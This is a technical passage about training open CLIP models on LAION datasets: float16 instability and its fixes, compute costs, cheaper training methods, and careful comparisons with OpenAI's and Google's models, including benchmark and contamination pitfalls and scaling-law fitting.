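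Ross Wightman was training L/14 at the same time on another computer. He planned 160 "virtual epochs" of 200 million samples each. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*, the loss spiked in epoch 75 and the run ended in NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation.

The two men and their colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints with a lower learning rate, a different schedule, gradient clipping or added normalisation layers. Most restarts failed within the same epoch as the original. A modified attention mechanism looked promising for L/14 until epoch 90, when the loss suddenly rose again. Beaumont found that bringing the learning rate down over 8 epochs, instead of the planned 256, got most of the performance out of H/14, though this meant ending its training early.

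Changing the format in which the GPUs stored numbers solved the problem. All three runs had used float16, a 16-bit format. Boris Dayma and Mitchell Wortsman suggested trying 32-bit numbers, and the test showed that the format was the cause. Wightman restarted L/14 from epoch 69 in float32, with a faster approximate mode for matrix multiplication, and finished the run about 10% slower than before. Beaumont switched H/14 and g/14 to bfloat16, another 16-bit format. H/14 became stable and sped up from 30 to 42 samples per second on each GPU.

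Cherti and colleagues describe the solution as "increasing precision", which is misleading for bfloat16. It keeps fewer digits of each number than float16 but can represent a much wider range, which the runs needed. Both formats have 16 bits, but bfloat16 uses eight of them for the exponent and float16 only five. This raises the largest number that can be represented from 65,504 to about 3 × 10³⁸.

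Because of these repairs, none of the three models was trained with the same settings throughout. Training for L/14 switched from float16 to float32 and from batches of about 80,000 to 86,016. Beaumont used batches of 32,000 for the first 8 billion samples of g/14 and 64,000 for the last 4 billion. The published list of settings gives only the later batch size for L/14 and g/14, so following it would not reproduce the original runs exactly.

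### Why float16 failed

Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, offer a more detailed explanation, attributing the failure of the H/14 run to the way the software scales the loss. Many gradients are too small for float16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor, initially 65,536, and divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. If any scaled gradient is too large for float16, the software skips the update and halves the factor. It doubles the factor only after 2,000 steps without an overflow. Ten overflows in quick succession would therefore reduce the factor to 64, and it would need 20,000 clean steps to recover. Meanwhile, small gradients round to zero and the loss slowly climbs.

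They also found that an out-of-date average in AdamW can cause sudden spikes in the loss. AdamW divides by the root of its average squared gradient. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 0.001 and jumps to 1. With PyTorch's default β2 of 0.999, the average of the squares rises only to about 0.001, whose root is 0.032. The new gradient is 32 times this root, when the ratio should be about 1. With β2 = 0.98, the ratio is 7.

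The researchers tracked this ratio in the layer that turns image patches into vectors. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in the ratio. They estimated a 1% probability of this happening by chance. They then modified AdamW to lower the learning rate whenever the ratio exceeds 1. The modified optimizer, StableAdamW, removed the spikes in an H/14 model and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping.

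Wortsman and colleagues could even train H/14 in float16 by keeping the scaling factor fixed and skipping only the affected part of an update. But their runs lasted only 20,000 steps and left out half the image patches, whereas the original failures came after more than 10 billion samples. Their explanation of those failures is plausible, but they show only one example of a loss spike driving the factor down, and they didn't repeat any of the long runs to confirm the explanation.

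Other teams have managed with float16. EVA-CLIP's developers trained a g/14-sized model on LAION-400M and reported in Weights & Biases' *ViT-g-14* that float16 with an adjustable scaling factor was stable throughout, so they didn't need bfloat16. They used smaller batches of 41,000 and started both encoders from pretrained weights. OpenAI trained its L/14 with batches of 32,768 on Nvidia's older V100 GPUs, which lack fast bfloat16 support, so it presumably used float16 too. These cases fit a remark by Cherti and colleagues that failures became more frequent as models and batches grew. Even their small ViT-B models became unstable when the batch size and learning rate were high enough.

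### Control runs

The study compares models that differ in batch size and in how the software drew the training samples, so the researchers checked whether these differences affect the results. They ran four kinds of control experiment on LAION-400M or a dataset of the same size, each with 13 billion samples, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| What they varied | Model | ImageNet accuracy |
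|---|---|---|
| Batch of 32,000 or 86,000 | B/32 | 62.9% or 63.37% |
| Batch of 32,000 or 64,000 | B/16 | 67.34% or 67.86% |
| Batch of 38,000 or 86,000 | L/14 | 72.8% or 72.98% |
| Nothing (the same run twice) | B/32 | 63.28% and 63.67% |
| Sampling with replacement | B/32 | 63.37%, against the two results above |
| Random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B, or LAION-400M | B/32 | 63.56% or 63.37% |

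Cherti and colleagues put the variation between repeated runs at around 0.1 points, but their two trials differ by 0.39. That is about as large as most of the other differences in the table, so a single pair of runs isn't enough to distinguish a small effect from chance. The larger batch did better for all three models, but the researchers also retuned the learning rate for the larger batches, so the gain might come from either change. A difference of half a point is small compared with the effects of scale they were studying, since L/14 beat B/32 by about ten points in the same controls.

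The last row supports treating LAION-400M as a smaller version of LAION-2B. LAION had collected the two separately, so some other difference between them could have been mistaken for an effect of size.

Sampling with replacement means the software draws files at random and may draw the same one again before it has used them all. This makes an interrupted run easier to resume, because nobody has to record which samples the model has seen. In a run of 13 billion samples from LAION-400M, each pair comes up about 32 times on average and almost none are missed. In a run of 3 billion samples from LAION-2B, random drawing would miss about 27% of the pairs. The control could not have detected any harm from that, though the model would still see about 1.7 billion different pairs.

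The study's most surprising result is that LAION models improve faster than OpenAI's at retrieval and more slowly at classification. All the published controls use ImageNet classification, so they don't show how batch size or chance affects retrieval.

### What the training cost in GPU-hours and energy

A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. These are the longest LAION-2B runs for each model, with the total for all 29 runs:

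| Model | Samples seen | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 34 billion | 824 | 51 | 42,307 | 14.8 |
| B/16 | 34 billion | 344 | 121 | 41,726 | 14.6 |
| L/14 | 34 billion | 384 | 319 | 122,509 | 42.9 |
| H/14 | 34 billion | 824 | 279 | 229,665 | 80.4 |
| g/14 | 13 billion | 800 | 137 | 109,392 | 38.3 |
| All 29 runs | | | | 1,058,318 | 370.4 |

The energy figures are estimates. They equal 0.35 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour in every row, and measured rates would be unlikely to match across such different runs.

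GPU-hours also depend on how efficiently a run uses its hardware. B/32 requires about a third of B/16's arithmetic per sample but took slightly more GPU-hours. A B/32 run on LAION-400M with the same number of samples, but 128 GPUs instead of 824, took 11,177 GPU-hours. The larger machine evidently spent most of its time on something other than arithmetic when training such a small model, perhaps loading data or exchanging vectors. L/14 ran more efficiently on many GPUs. In a speed test on 1,024 GPUs, each GPU did 84% as much work as in a group of four.

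The L/14 row allows a check on whether the figures are plausible. The model needs 87.73 billion multiply-accumulate operations (GMAC) for each image and its text. Each consists of a multiplication and an addition, so it counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP). Training also requires a backward pass, which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total is therefore six FLOP per multiply-accumulate:

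$$87.73\times10^{9}\times 34\times10^{9}\times 6\approx 1.8\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Dividing this total by 122,509 GPU-hours, or 441 million GPU-seconds, gives about 40 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU. An A100's theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic is 312 trillion, so the figure is low but believable for a real run. The factor of six doesn't count the part of the forward pass that Wightman's run recomputed during the backward pass to save memory.

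Cherti and colleagues plot accuracy against GMAC per sample multiplied by samples seen, which covers only the forward pass. On that scale the L/14 run comes to 3 × 10²¹ multiply-accumulates, a sixth of its training FLOP. The choice of unit multiplies every run's compute by the same factor, so it changes a scaling law's constant but not its exponent, and a point copied from one paper's graph to another's could end up in the wrong place.

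The listed hours probably leave out much of the failed work. At the bfloat16 speed of 42 samples per second per GPU, H/14 would need 273 hours to process 34 billion samples on 824 GPUs, close to the listed 279. If half the run had used float16, at 30 samples per second per GPU, it would have taken about 327 hours, even without the abandoned restarts. Faulty GPUs caused further delays, because the GPUs wait for each other at every step and one that froze or slowed down held up the rest. Beaumont wrote a tool to find and exclude them.

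Radford and colleagues reported that OpenAI's largest vision transformer, L/14, took 12 days to train on 256 V100s (about 74,000 GPU-hours), and its largest ResNet took 18 days on 592 V100s (about 256,000). The nearest LAION equivalent to L/14, trained on 13 billion samples from LAION-400M, took 46,735 GPU-hours on A100s. The A100's theoretical speed is two and a half times the V100's, so OpenAI seems to have used its hardware more efficiently, reaching about 20% of the theoretical maximum compared with 13% for the LAION model.

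LAION used other organizations' computers because it did not own one large enough. The L/14 model and the smaller ones in Beaumont's account were trained on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer with 3,744 A100s in Jülich, Germany, using time granted by the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing. Stability AI, a company that develops image generators, provided the cluster for H/14 and g/14. Beaumont had stopped g/14 early to test the stability fix with less compute. Jenia Jitsev later trained a version whose name lists 34 billion samples and batches of 88,000. He used both JUWELS Booster and the Stability AI cluster, according to PaddleNLP's *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*.

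### Dropping patches, and the bigG/14 run

Few groups could afford to repeat even one of the large runs, so researchers soon looked for ways to do less computation per image. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2022) introduced FLIP, which removes a random half or three quarters of each image's patches during training and encodes only the rest. The shorter sequence takes less time and memory to process. After training, the model receives whole images.

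Researchers at Meta tested FLIP with an L/16 model, using about 2.6 billion samples from LAION-400M per run. Removing half the image patches halved the training time and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.6% to 68.5% at the same batch size. Using the freed memory to double the batch size raised accuracy to 69.6%. Removing three quarters of the patches cut training time to a third, and accuracy was 68.2% with a batch four times as large. Much of the remaining loss came from training on partial images but testing on whole ones, since a brief final phase of training on whole images raised this model's accuracy to 69.5%.

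Batch size mattered more here than in the controls by Cherti and colleagues. Increasing the batch from 16,000 to 64,000 pairs raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.4% when half the patches were removed. These runs were only a fifth as long as the controls, so an effect that is small after 13 billion samples may be larger after 3 billion. That could matter for the shortest B/32 runs on LAION data, because the one on 80 million pairs used a batch of 32,768 and the two on larger datasets used 88,064.

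The Meta team also put the training of OpenCLIP's H/14 at 5,600 GPU-days and estimated that FLIP could save 3,360 of them, or 60%. The hours that Cherti and colleagues list for that model come to about 9,600 GPU-days, so a 60% saving would be over 5,700.

LAION used FLIP for its largest model, bigG/14, whose encoders have 2.5 billion parameters combined. Mitchell Wortsman trained it on Stability AI's computers and describes two phases of training in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP* (2023). The first phase covered 32 billion samples from LAION-2B with half the patches removed, on 512 to 760 A100s with 80 GB of memory each. A full similarity table for the batch of 160,000 pairs would have taken over 100 GB, more than one GPU could hold.

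The larger model, batch and learning rate again made training unstable, this time during the warm-up and despite bfloat16. Wortsman lengthened the warm-up to 13,000 steps, lowered β2 to 0.95, and used layer scale, which multiplies each block's output by trainable factors. After the first phase, the model reached 79.07% accuracy on ImageNet.

For the second phase, Wortsman trained on whole images in three runs of 2 billion, 4 billion and about 0.7 billion samples. The last run used a subset of LAION-2B that LAION had filtered for attractive images and deduplicated. The three models scored between 79.2% and 79.45%, short of his goal of 80%. He then averaged their weights (a "model soup"), and the combined model reached 80.1%. The smaller models were not averaged this way, so a scaling curve that includes bigG/14 mixes the gain from averaging with the gain from scale.

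Wortsman does not report total GPU-hours, but his training speeds allow an estimate. In the first phase, each GPU processed 43.4 to 46.9 samples per second, so 32 billion samples took 190,000 to 205,000 GPU-hours. The second phase used whole images, which lowered the speed to 20.4 samples per second, so its 6.7 billion samples took about 91,000 GPU-hours. The total is between 280,000 and 300,000 GPU-hours. Without FLIP, the first phase alone would have taken about 436,000 GPU-hours at the whole-image speed.

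### Smaller images and shorter captions

*CLIPA-v2* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023) cut compute much further by shrinking the images. It built on the group's earlier finding that larger encoders lose less accuracy when their inputs get shorter. They first trained an H/14 on 12.8 billion pairs with images only 84 pixels wide, which gives 36 patches per image instead of the 256 at the usual 224 pixels. They also cut captions to 8 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 32 in the later full-resolution phase. They then trained the model on 512 million samples at 224 pixels with 30% of the patches removed, and on 128 million at 336 pixels with 40% removed.

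The group estimated that this took 8,640 GPU-hours and would cost $13,613 at cloud prices. For OpenCLIP's H/14, they calculated 216,712 GPU-hours and $247,864, based on Beaumont's training speeds. The cheaper model, also trained on LAION-2B, scored slightly higher on ImageNet. At the prices in the group's comparison, about $1.14 to $1.58 per GPU-hour, all 29 runs by Cherti and colleagues would have cost $1.2 million to $1.7 million.

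The 25-fold difference in GPU-hours overstates the gain from the method. CLIPA-v2 needed about 13 times less arithmetic than OpenCLIP, partly because it saw two fifths as many samples. The remaining factor of nearly two comes from doing more arithmetic per GPU-hour. Li and colleagues estimated CLIPA-v2's hours from a single machine with eight 80 GB A100s, which avoids delays from communication between hundreds of GPUs. OpenCLIP's figure comes from a real run on 824 GPUs with half the memory each.

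Their figure of 232,448 GPU-hours for bigG/14 is also well below the 280,000 or more that Wortsman's speeds imply. If the higher number is right, the model would have cost about $440,000 instead of the $366,105 they give.

Lower-precision arithmetic also speeds up training, though by less than changing the images does. Wortsman and colleagues trained an H/14 model using 8-bit integers for most of the multiplications and 16 bits for the step most sensitive to rounding. Training ran 13% to 25% faster, depending on the software they compared it with, and accuracy fell by 0.1 points in a short test.

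Not all recent projects have adopted the recipe that needs the least compute. In 2025 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues trained openMaMMUT-L/14, whose text network also learns to write captions, on 12.8 billion samples in about 35,300 GPU-hours. That is less than a third of the GPU-hours L/14 took in 2022, but openMaMMUT-L/14 trained on fewer samples and used only about a quarter fewer GPU-hours per sample.

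## Comparing the open models with OpenAI's

Comparing LAION's data with OpenAI's is fairest when everything else is as similar as possible. Schuhmann and colleagues trained OpenAI's three vision transformer designs on LAION-400M, going through the data 32 times, as OpenAI had done with its own 400 million pairs. Batch sizes and learning rates differed a little. Tested on ImageNet with the same prompts, the LAION models trailed OpenAI's by 0.4 percentage points for B/32, 1.3 for B/16 and 2.8 for L/14.

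The five ImageNet robustness sets show the same trend. These are the LAION-400M models' scores minus OpenAI's, in points:

| Test set | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.4 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +4.0 | +0.2 | −3.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +7.1 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | −0.3 | −3.8 | −9.1 |
| ImageNet-A | −9.9 | −16.7 | −24.3 |

In every row, OpenAI's results improve relative to LAION's as the model grows. At B/32, LAION's deficit on ImageNet is 0.4 points, about the difference between two identical training runs, so a team that tested only this size could have concluded that the two datasets were equally good for ImageNet. The two B/32 models also have the same average over the five robustness sets, 48.7%, because LAION's lead on drawings and other renditions cancels its deficit on ImageNet-A. For L/14, the averages are 63.2%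 for LAION and 71.4% for OpenAI.

Schuhmann and colleagues could not explain the 24-point gap on ImageNet-A. They doubted it matters much elsewhere, because ImageNet-A was built from photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong. That argument doesn't apply to ObjectNet, whose creators paid people to take new photographs in their homes. Those photographs are unlikely to be in either training set, and OpenAI's L/14 still leads by 9.1 points.

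These scores date from 2022 and 2023, and newer open datasets have since changed the standings.

### Closing the ImageNet gap with more data and compute

Cherti and colleagues came much closer by training L/14 on LAION-2B for 34 billion samples. Their model reached 75.2% on ImageNet, against 75.5% for OpenAI's. But OpenAI trained on only 12.8 billion samples, so the LAION model took about 2.6 times the compute. LAION-2B also has more than five times as many image-text pairs as OpenAI's dataset.

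Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023) estimated in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* that roughly 700 million of the dataset's images, about a third, are duplicates. That leaves around 1.6 billion distinct images, four times OpenAI's total if OpenAI's set had no duplicates, which outsiders can't check.

The L/14 runs on LAION data show that the model needed both the extra data and the longer training:

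| L/14 trained on | 13 billion samples | 34 billion samples |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 73.1% | 73.9% |
| LAION-2B | 73.1% | 75.2% |

Longer training alone added 0.9 points and more data alone added almost nothing, but together they added 2.1. When trained for as long as OpenAI's model, the open L/14 was still about 2.4 points behind it, even with the larger LAION dataset.

The L/14 model trained on LAION reproduces OpenAI's ImageNet result in the loose sense that it equals the score with the same architecture, and that may be enough for someone who wants an open replacement. It isn't a strict reproduction, because the training pairs were different. Nor does it show that the two datasets are equally good, since LAION's pairs were less useful to L/14, sample for sample, for learning ImageNet's classes.

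The LAION models support the general claim about robustness in OpenAI's paper. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained a B/32 on about 200 million LAION pairs and ImageNet's training images. They first removed the LAION images that most resembled the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. The model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the drawings. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on the drawings. OpenAI's general claim about compute also holds on LAION data, though at different rates.

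### The result depends on the task

The two L/14 models, nearly tied above, differ more on other tasks. The LAION-2B model has a Recall@5 of 71.1% for finding the right COCO photograph for a caption, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's. The LAION-2B model is also 15 points better at naming car models, but almost 18 points worse at reading house numbers.

Cherti and colleagues tested both models on eight classification tasks that zero-shot models find hard. They then fine-tuned each model's image encoder on all eight tasks together and tested it again. These are the accuracies in percent:

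| Task | OpenAI, zero-shot | LAION-2B, zero-shot | OpenAI, fine-tuned | LAION-2B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.8 | 92.7 | 90.9 | 94.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 55.3 | 62.8 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 60.2 | 64.4 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50.6 | 56.1 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 76.4 | 54.1 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| RESISC45 (aerial scenes) | 71.1 | 73.3 | 96.3 | 96.1 |
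| SUN397 (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 68.3 | 73.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.5 | 40.8 | 97.4 | 97.1 |
| Average | 64.7 | 64.7 | 93.5 | 94.0 |

LAION's and OpenAI's models have the same average zero-shot score across the eight tasks. LAION's model scores higher on six of them, but its much lower scores on the two digit tasks offset those gains.

LAION-2B's size doesn't fully explain the differences on cars and retrieval, because they also appear when both datasets have 400 million pairs. At that size, LAION's L/14 led by 11.7 points on cars. At finding COCO photographs from their captions, the LAION models led by 5.5 points with B/32, 5.4 with B/16 and 7.2 with L/14. LAION's B/32 scored 60.3%, about the same as OpenAI's L/14 (60.0%), which needs about 12 times as much arithmetic per pair. LAION's lead was smaller, at 2.2 to 3.6 points, for finding captions for photographs.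 COCO and Flickr30K both consist of Flickr photographs with captions that people wrote for research, so these tests can't establish whether the advantage extends to other kinds of search, a question Schuhmann and colleagues left open.

The digit results are less reliable. LAION's L/14 scored 76.1% on MNIST when trained on LAION-400M, about the same as OpenAI's, but only 54.1% after longer training on LAION-2B. The larger H/14, also trained on LAION-2B, scored 72.8%. Because LAION's own models vary this much, a 22-point gap on MNIST is weak evidence that LAION's data differs from OpenAI's.

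Published SVHN scores differ even for the same model. Cherti and colleagues list the LAION-2B L/14 at 40.8% in one table and 46.3% in another. OpenAI's B/32 gets 31.6% in their study and 13.4% in the earlier one by Schuhmann and colleagues. Since OpenAI's weights didn't change, the difference must come from the test procedure, perhaps from the prompts. It is large enough to change which model comes out ahead, as the LAION-400M B/32 scores 14 points higher than OpenAI's in the earlier study and one point lower in the later one. For L/14, OpenAI's lead is at least ten points whichever figures one uses, so that difference is probably real.

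### One test can decide the average

On VTAB+, an average over 35 tasks, the L/14 model trained on LAION-2B scores 54.6% and OpenAI's scores 55.8%. When both are trained on 400 million pairs, the open model scores 51.8% and OpenAI's 55.7%. Much of both gaps comes from a single medical test.

In the test, Diabetic Retinopathy, the model grades an eye disease from photographs of the retina. About 74% of the images belong to one of the five classes. OpenAI's L/14 scored 73.3%, about what always naming that class would score, while the LAION-400M L/14 scored 6.0%. When Schuhmann and colleagues instead averaged the accuracy on each of the five classes, the OpenAI and LAION models differed by at most 2.1 points, and none exceeded 25.4%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

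None of the models could do the task, but they failed in ways that produce very different scores under ordinary accuracy. The 67-point difference on Diabetic Retinopathy accounts for 1.9 of the 3.9 points between the two averages. The LAION-2B L/14 scored 21.1% on this test, which lowers its average by about 1.5 points relative to OpenAI's model, more than the whole 1.2-point gap between them. Without the test, it would lead by about 0.3 points.

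Other tests in the collection are almost useless for comparing the models. Six of them measure whether a model can identify an object's position, orientation, distance or a similar property. Both of the L/14 models trained on 400 million pairs score within about two points of random guessing on these six, so a tie shows only that neither model can do the task.

Counting wins gives less weight to a single extreme result than averaging does. With 400 million pairs each, LAION's B/32 beats OpenAI's on 15 tests and loses on 20, although LAION's average is slightly higher. LAION's L/14 wins 11, loses 23 and ties one. OpenAI's advantage by this count grows with model size, as it does on ImageNet.

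### What labelled training data changes

Zero-shot accuracy depends on both encoders. The image encoder may separate two classes well while the text encoder maps their names to the wrong points in the shared embedding space. Training a classifier on top of the image encoder with labelled images helps show which encoder is responsible for the errors.

Most of the differences on the eight tasks shrink or disappear after fine-tuning. The SVHN gap falls from 17.6 points to 0.4, and the MNIST gap from 22.3 to 0.1. Cars is the exception, where LAION's model is still 3.6 points ahead. Cherti and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder, for only 2,000 steps of 128 images, and kept the class vectors from the text encoder fixed. Both image encoders could evidently learn to read digits with little training. But scores on several of these tasks are now close to 100%, so they would be similar even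 if the models were rather different.

Differences between pretrained models are easier to see with linear probes than after fine-tuning. On the original VTAB collection, the L/14 model trained on LAION-400M scored 74.0% with a linear probe, OpenAI's scored 73.8%, and the LAION-2B version scored 74.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the LAION-2B model led by 3 points.

On ImageNet, however, the LAION-400M L/14 trailed OpenAI's by 2.6 points with a probe (81.8% and 84.4%), almost as much as in the zero-shot test. The LAION-2B version trailed by 0.9 points, more than its zero-shot deficit of 0.3. OpenAI's image vectors therefore separate the ImageNet classes better, and badly placed class names can't be the main reason for its lead, since a probe doesn't use them.

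Fine-tuning the whole image encoder on ImageNet brings the L/14 models closer together again, at 87.3% for LAION-2B and 87.9% for OpenAI. LAION's B/32 and B/16 are slightly ahead of OpenAI's after the same fine-tuning. On ImageNet-A, though, OpenAI's fine-tuned L/14 still leads by almost 12 points.

### Test images in the training data

A web crawl can easily pick up test images, and a model might then score well because it was trained on them. To check for this, Cherti and colleagues computed a perceptual hash for each image in LAION-400M and looked for test images with the same hash.

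They found matches for about 1% of the images in most of the main test sets: 1.02% for ImageNet, 1.12% for COCO and 1.30% for Flickr30K. The share was 3.80% for ImageNet-R and 5.15% for ImageNet-Sketch, but only 0.10% for ObjectNet. They then removed the matches from the two most affected sets and scored H/14 again. Its accuracy fell from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and rose from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch.

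Overlap at these rates is too small to explain the largest gaps. Even if 1.12% of COCO's photographs are duplicates and the model finds all of them only because it has seen them before, that would account for about one point of the LAION-2B L/14's ten-point lead over OpenAI's model.

However, the researchers searched for duplicates in LAION-400M even though they had trained H/14 on LAION-2B, which is almost six times as large. A test image that occurs only in LAION-2B would have stayed in the deduplicated test set.

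Perceptual hashing also misses copies altered enough to change the hash, and it can match unrelated pictures that have plain backgrounds. Many drawings have plain backgrounds, so the 5.15% figure for ImageNet-Sketch probably includes some false matches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by comparing CLIP image vectors instead. They found 3.1% for ImageNet-Sketch and 0.14% for ImageNet's validation images, where hashing had given a rate seven times as high.

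Comparing vectors can miss altered copies. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used this method to search seven datasets, including LAION-400M, and found that up to 10% of a test set's images had an identical or nearly identical copy in training data. They also report that leaked images generally raised scores. But when they tested the method on images they had altered, for example by rotating or recolouring them, their threshold caught only 16% of the copies, so their search may have missed many.

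Automatic matches can also be wrong. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) searched three other web datasets with a network trained to recognise copies. The network flagged 1,195 pairs, but manual inspection confirmed only 15 overlapping test images. Cherti and colleagues looked at examples of their matches but don't report how many were genuine.

Training images that resemble the test images may matter more than exact copies. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 8.3 million training images that were too similar to ImageNet-Sketch, the retrained B/32's accuracy on that set fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Removing 5.7 million images in a similar experiment for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. OpenAI's B/32 scores 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69.2% on ImageNet-R. Much of LAION's lead on ImageNet-Sketch, and nearly all of it on ImageNet-R, may therefore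 come from having more pictures in the same style. However, the comparison removes similar images only from LAION, since nobody outside OpenAI can remove them from OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's training data also overlaps with test sets such as Country211, which measures how well a model identifies the country where a photograph was taken. Both draw on YFCC100M, and Radford and colleagues found 21.5% of Country211's images in their training data. They estimated that the overlap raised their model's score by only 0.2 points, possibly because the training captions often don't mention the place.

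### Google's models are poor yardsticks

OpenAI's CLIP is not the only model against which people have measured the LAION versions. Google's researchers had trained several larger systems of the same general kind, and some score much higher on ImageNet. Beaumont and Cherti and colleagues list these results beside LAION's H/14:

| Model | ImageNet | Finding COCO photographs (Recall@5) |
|---|---|---|
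| H/14 on LAION-2B | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% | 69.8% |
| LiT | 85.2% | Not listed |
| BASIC | 85.7% | Not listed |
| CoCa | 86.1% | 74.2% |

H/14 differs from the models in the bottom three rows in scale and training procedure as well as in the openness of its data, so the gap of seven or eight points isn't evidence that open data is worse. BASIC used 6.6 billion private pairs and LiT used 4 billion. BASIC's image encoder alone has 2.4 billion parameters, against 632 million for H/14's. The developers of LiT and BASIC first trained the image encoder on labelled images and only then matched images with text, and CoCa was trained to write captions as well as to match them to images.

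Training labels are the biggest problem for an ImageNet comparison. LiT, BASIC and CoCa all used versions of JFT, Google's private collection of labelled images. BASIC's developers turned JFT labels into captions by joining the class names with "and", which supplied 5 billion of its 6.6 billion image-text pairs. Researchers who compared the lists of classes by hand found a JFT counterpart for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. These models were therefore trained on labelled examples of nearly every ImageNet class, even if not on ImageNet's own training images, so "zero-shot" has a weaker meaning for them than for CLIP.

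CoCa's scores fit this explanation. CoCa beats H/14 by about eight points on ImageNet but by only 0.8 points on COCO image retrieval, where JFT's class labels should help less. Its captioning objective and larger size could also have contributed, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the labels.

ALIGN is closer to CLIP, but its developers used a different type of image encoder and 1.8 billion private image-text pairs. H/14 beats ALIGN on both tests in the table, but it also processed 34 billion samples in training, compared with ALIGN's 20 billion, so the results don't prove that LAION's data is better. When LAION made these comparisons, Google had released neither the models nor their data, so nobody outside Google could test the models with LAION's prompts.

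### How to judge a claimed match

Someone who reads that an open model "matches CLIP" can check the claim as follows:

1. Compare models with the same architecture and image size. OpenAI's headline score of 76.2% comes from an L/14 that it trained further on 336-pixel images. The right comparison for LAION's 224-pixel L/14 is 75.5%.
2. Look up the number of pairs and the number of samples seen, since more of either can make up for worse data.
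3. Run both models with the same prompts, class names and code. Copying one score from each paper is risky, as the two SVHN results for OpenAI's B/32 show.
4. Test several kinds of task, including retrieval in both directions, and read the individual scores before the average. Set aside tests on which both models are close to guessing, and average over classes where one class dominates.
5. Compare the gap with the noise between identical runs, which can reach about 0.4 points on ImageNet. Small test sets add more uncertainty: one test in VTAB+, on the distance to the nearest vehicle, has only 711 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.5 points at 20% accuracy.
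6. Repeat the comparison with at least one other model size, since a tie between two small models may not last when both get larger.

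## Measuring how accuracy grows with compute on each dataset

Two datasets can produce equally accurate models at one size but not at another, so comparing a single model from each doesn't show which dataset would be better for a larger model. Researchers can instead fit a scaling law, a curve that relates error to training compute across many models. In slides for their paper, Cherti and colleagues list three uses for such curves: predicting how larger models will perform, choosing the best model size for a given budget, and comparing datasets, architectures or losses. They fitted one curve to their LAION models and another to OpenAI's, and found that error falls with compute at different rates for the two groups.

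### From 29 runs to one line

The study's 29 runs cover 29 of the 45 possible combinations of model, dataset and training length, because H/14 and g/14 had only one run each, both on LAION-2B. These are the zero-shot ImageNet accuracies in percent, with the compute for each row:

| Model | Samples seen | Compute (10¹¹ GMAC) | LAION-80M | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 3 billion | 0.22 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
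| B/32 | 13 billion | 0.95 | 56.5 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| B/32 | 34 billion | 2.5 | 56.4 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| B/16 | 3 billion | 0.62 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| B/16 | 13 billion | 2.6 | 60.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 |
| B/16 | 34 billion | 7.0 | 61.3 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| L/14 | 3 billion | 2.6 | 61.1 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| L/14 | 13 billion | 11 | 64.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| L/14 | 34 billion | 30 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 75.2 |
| g/14 | 13 billion | 37 | | | 76.7 |
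| H/14 | 34 billion | 65 | | | 78.0 |

Compute is again GMAC per sample times samples seen, with 7.4 GMAC per sample for B/32 and 191 for H/14. It doesn't depend on dataset size, so for the same model and number of samples seen, repeating 80 million pairs hundreds of times counts the same as training on 2 billion pairs.

Models trained with the same compute can differ in accuracy. Three rows of the table come to about 2.6 × 10¹¹ GMAC: B/32 with 34 billion samples, B/16 with 13 billion and L/14 with 3 billion. Their best scores are 66.5%, 68.1% and 69.3%, so at this level of compute a large model trained on fewer samples beats a small one trained on more. Cherti and colleagues divided the compute axis into bins and kept only the best model in each. These models approximate the Pareto frontier, which is the lowest error reached in the study for a given amount of compute.

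To these survivors they fitted a power law,

$$E=\beta C^{\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the error, $C$ is the compute and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log E=\log\beta+\alpha\log C$, so a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes and $\alpha$ is its slope. The slope is negative because error falls as compute grows.

The two ends of the table give a rough estimate of the scaling exponent. Between the B/32 run on LAION-2B that used the least compute and H/14, compute grows 292-fold and the error falls from 42.6% to 22.0%, or to 0.517 of its starting value. Dividing log 0.517 by log 292 gives an exponent of −0.116, compared with −0.11 from the researchers' fit through all the bins.

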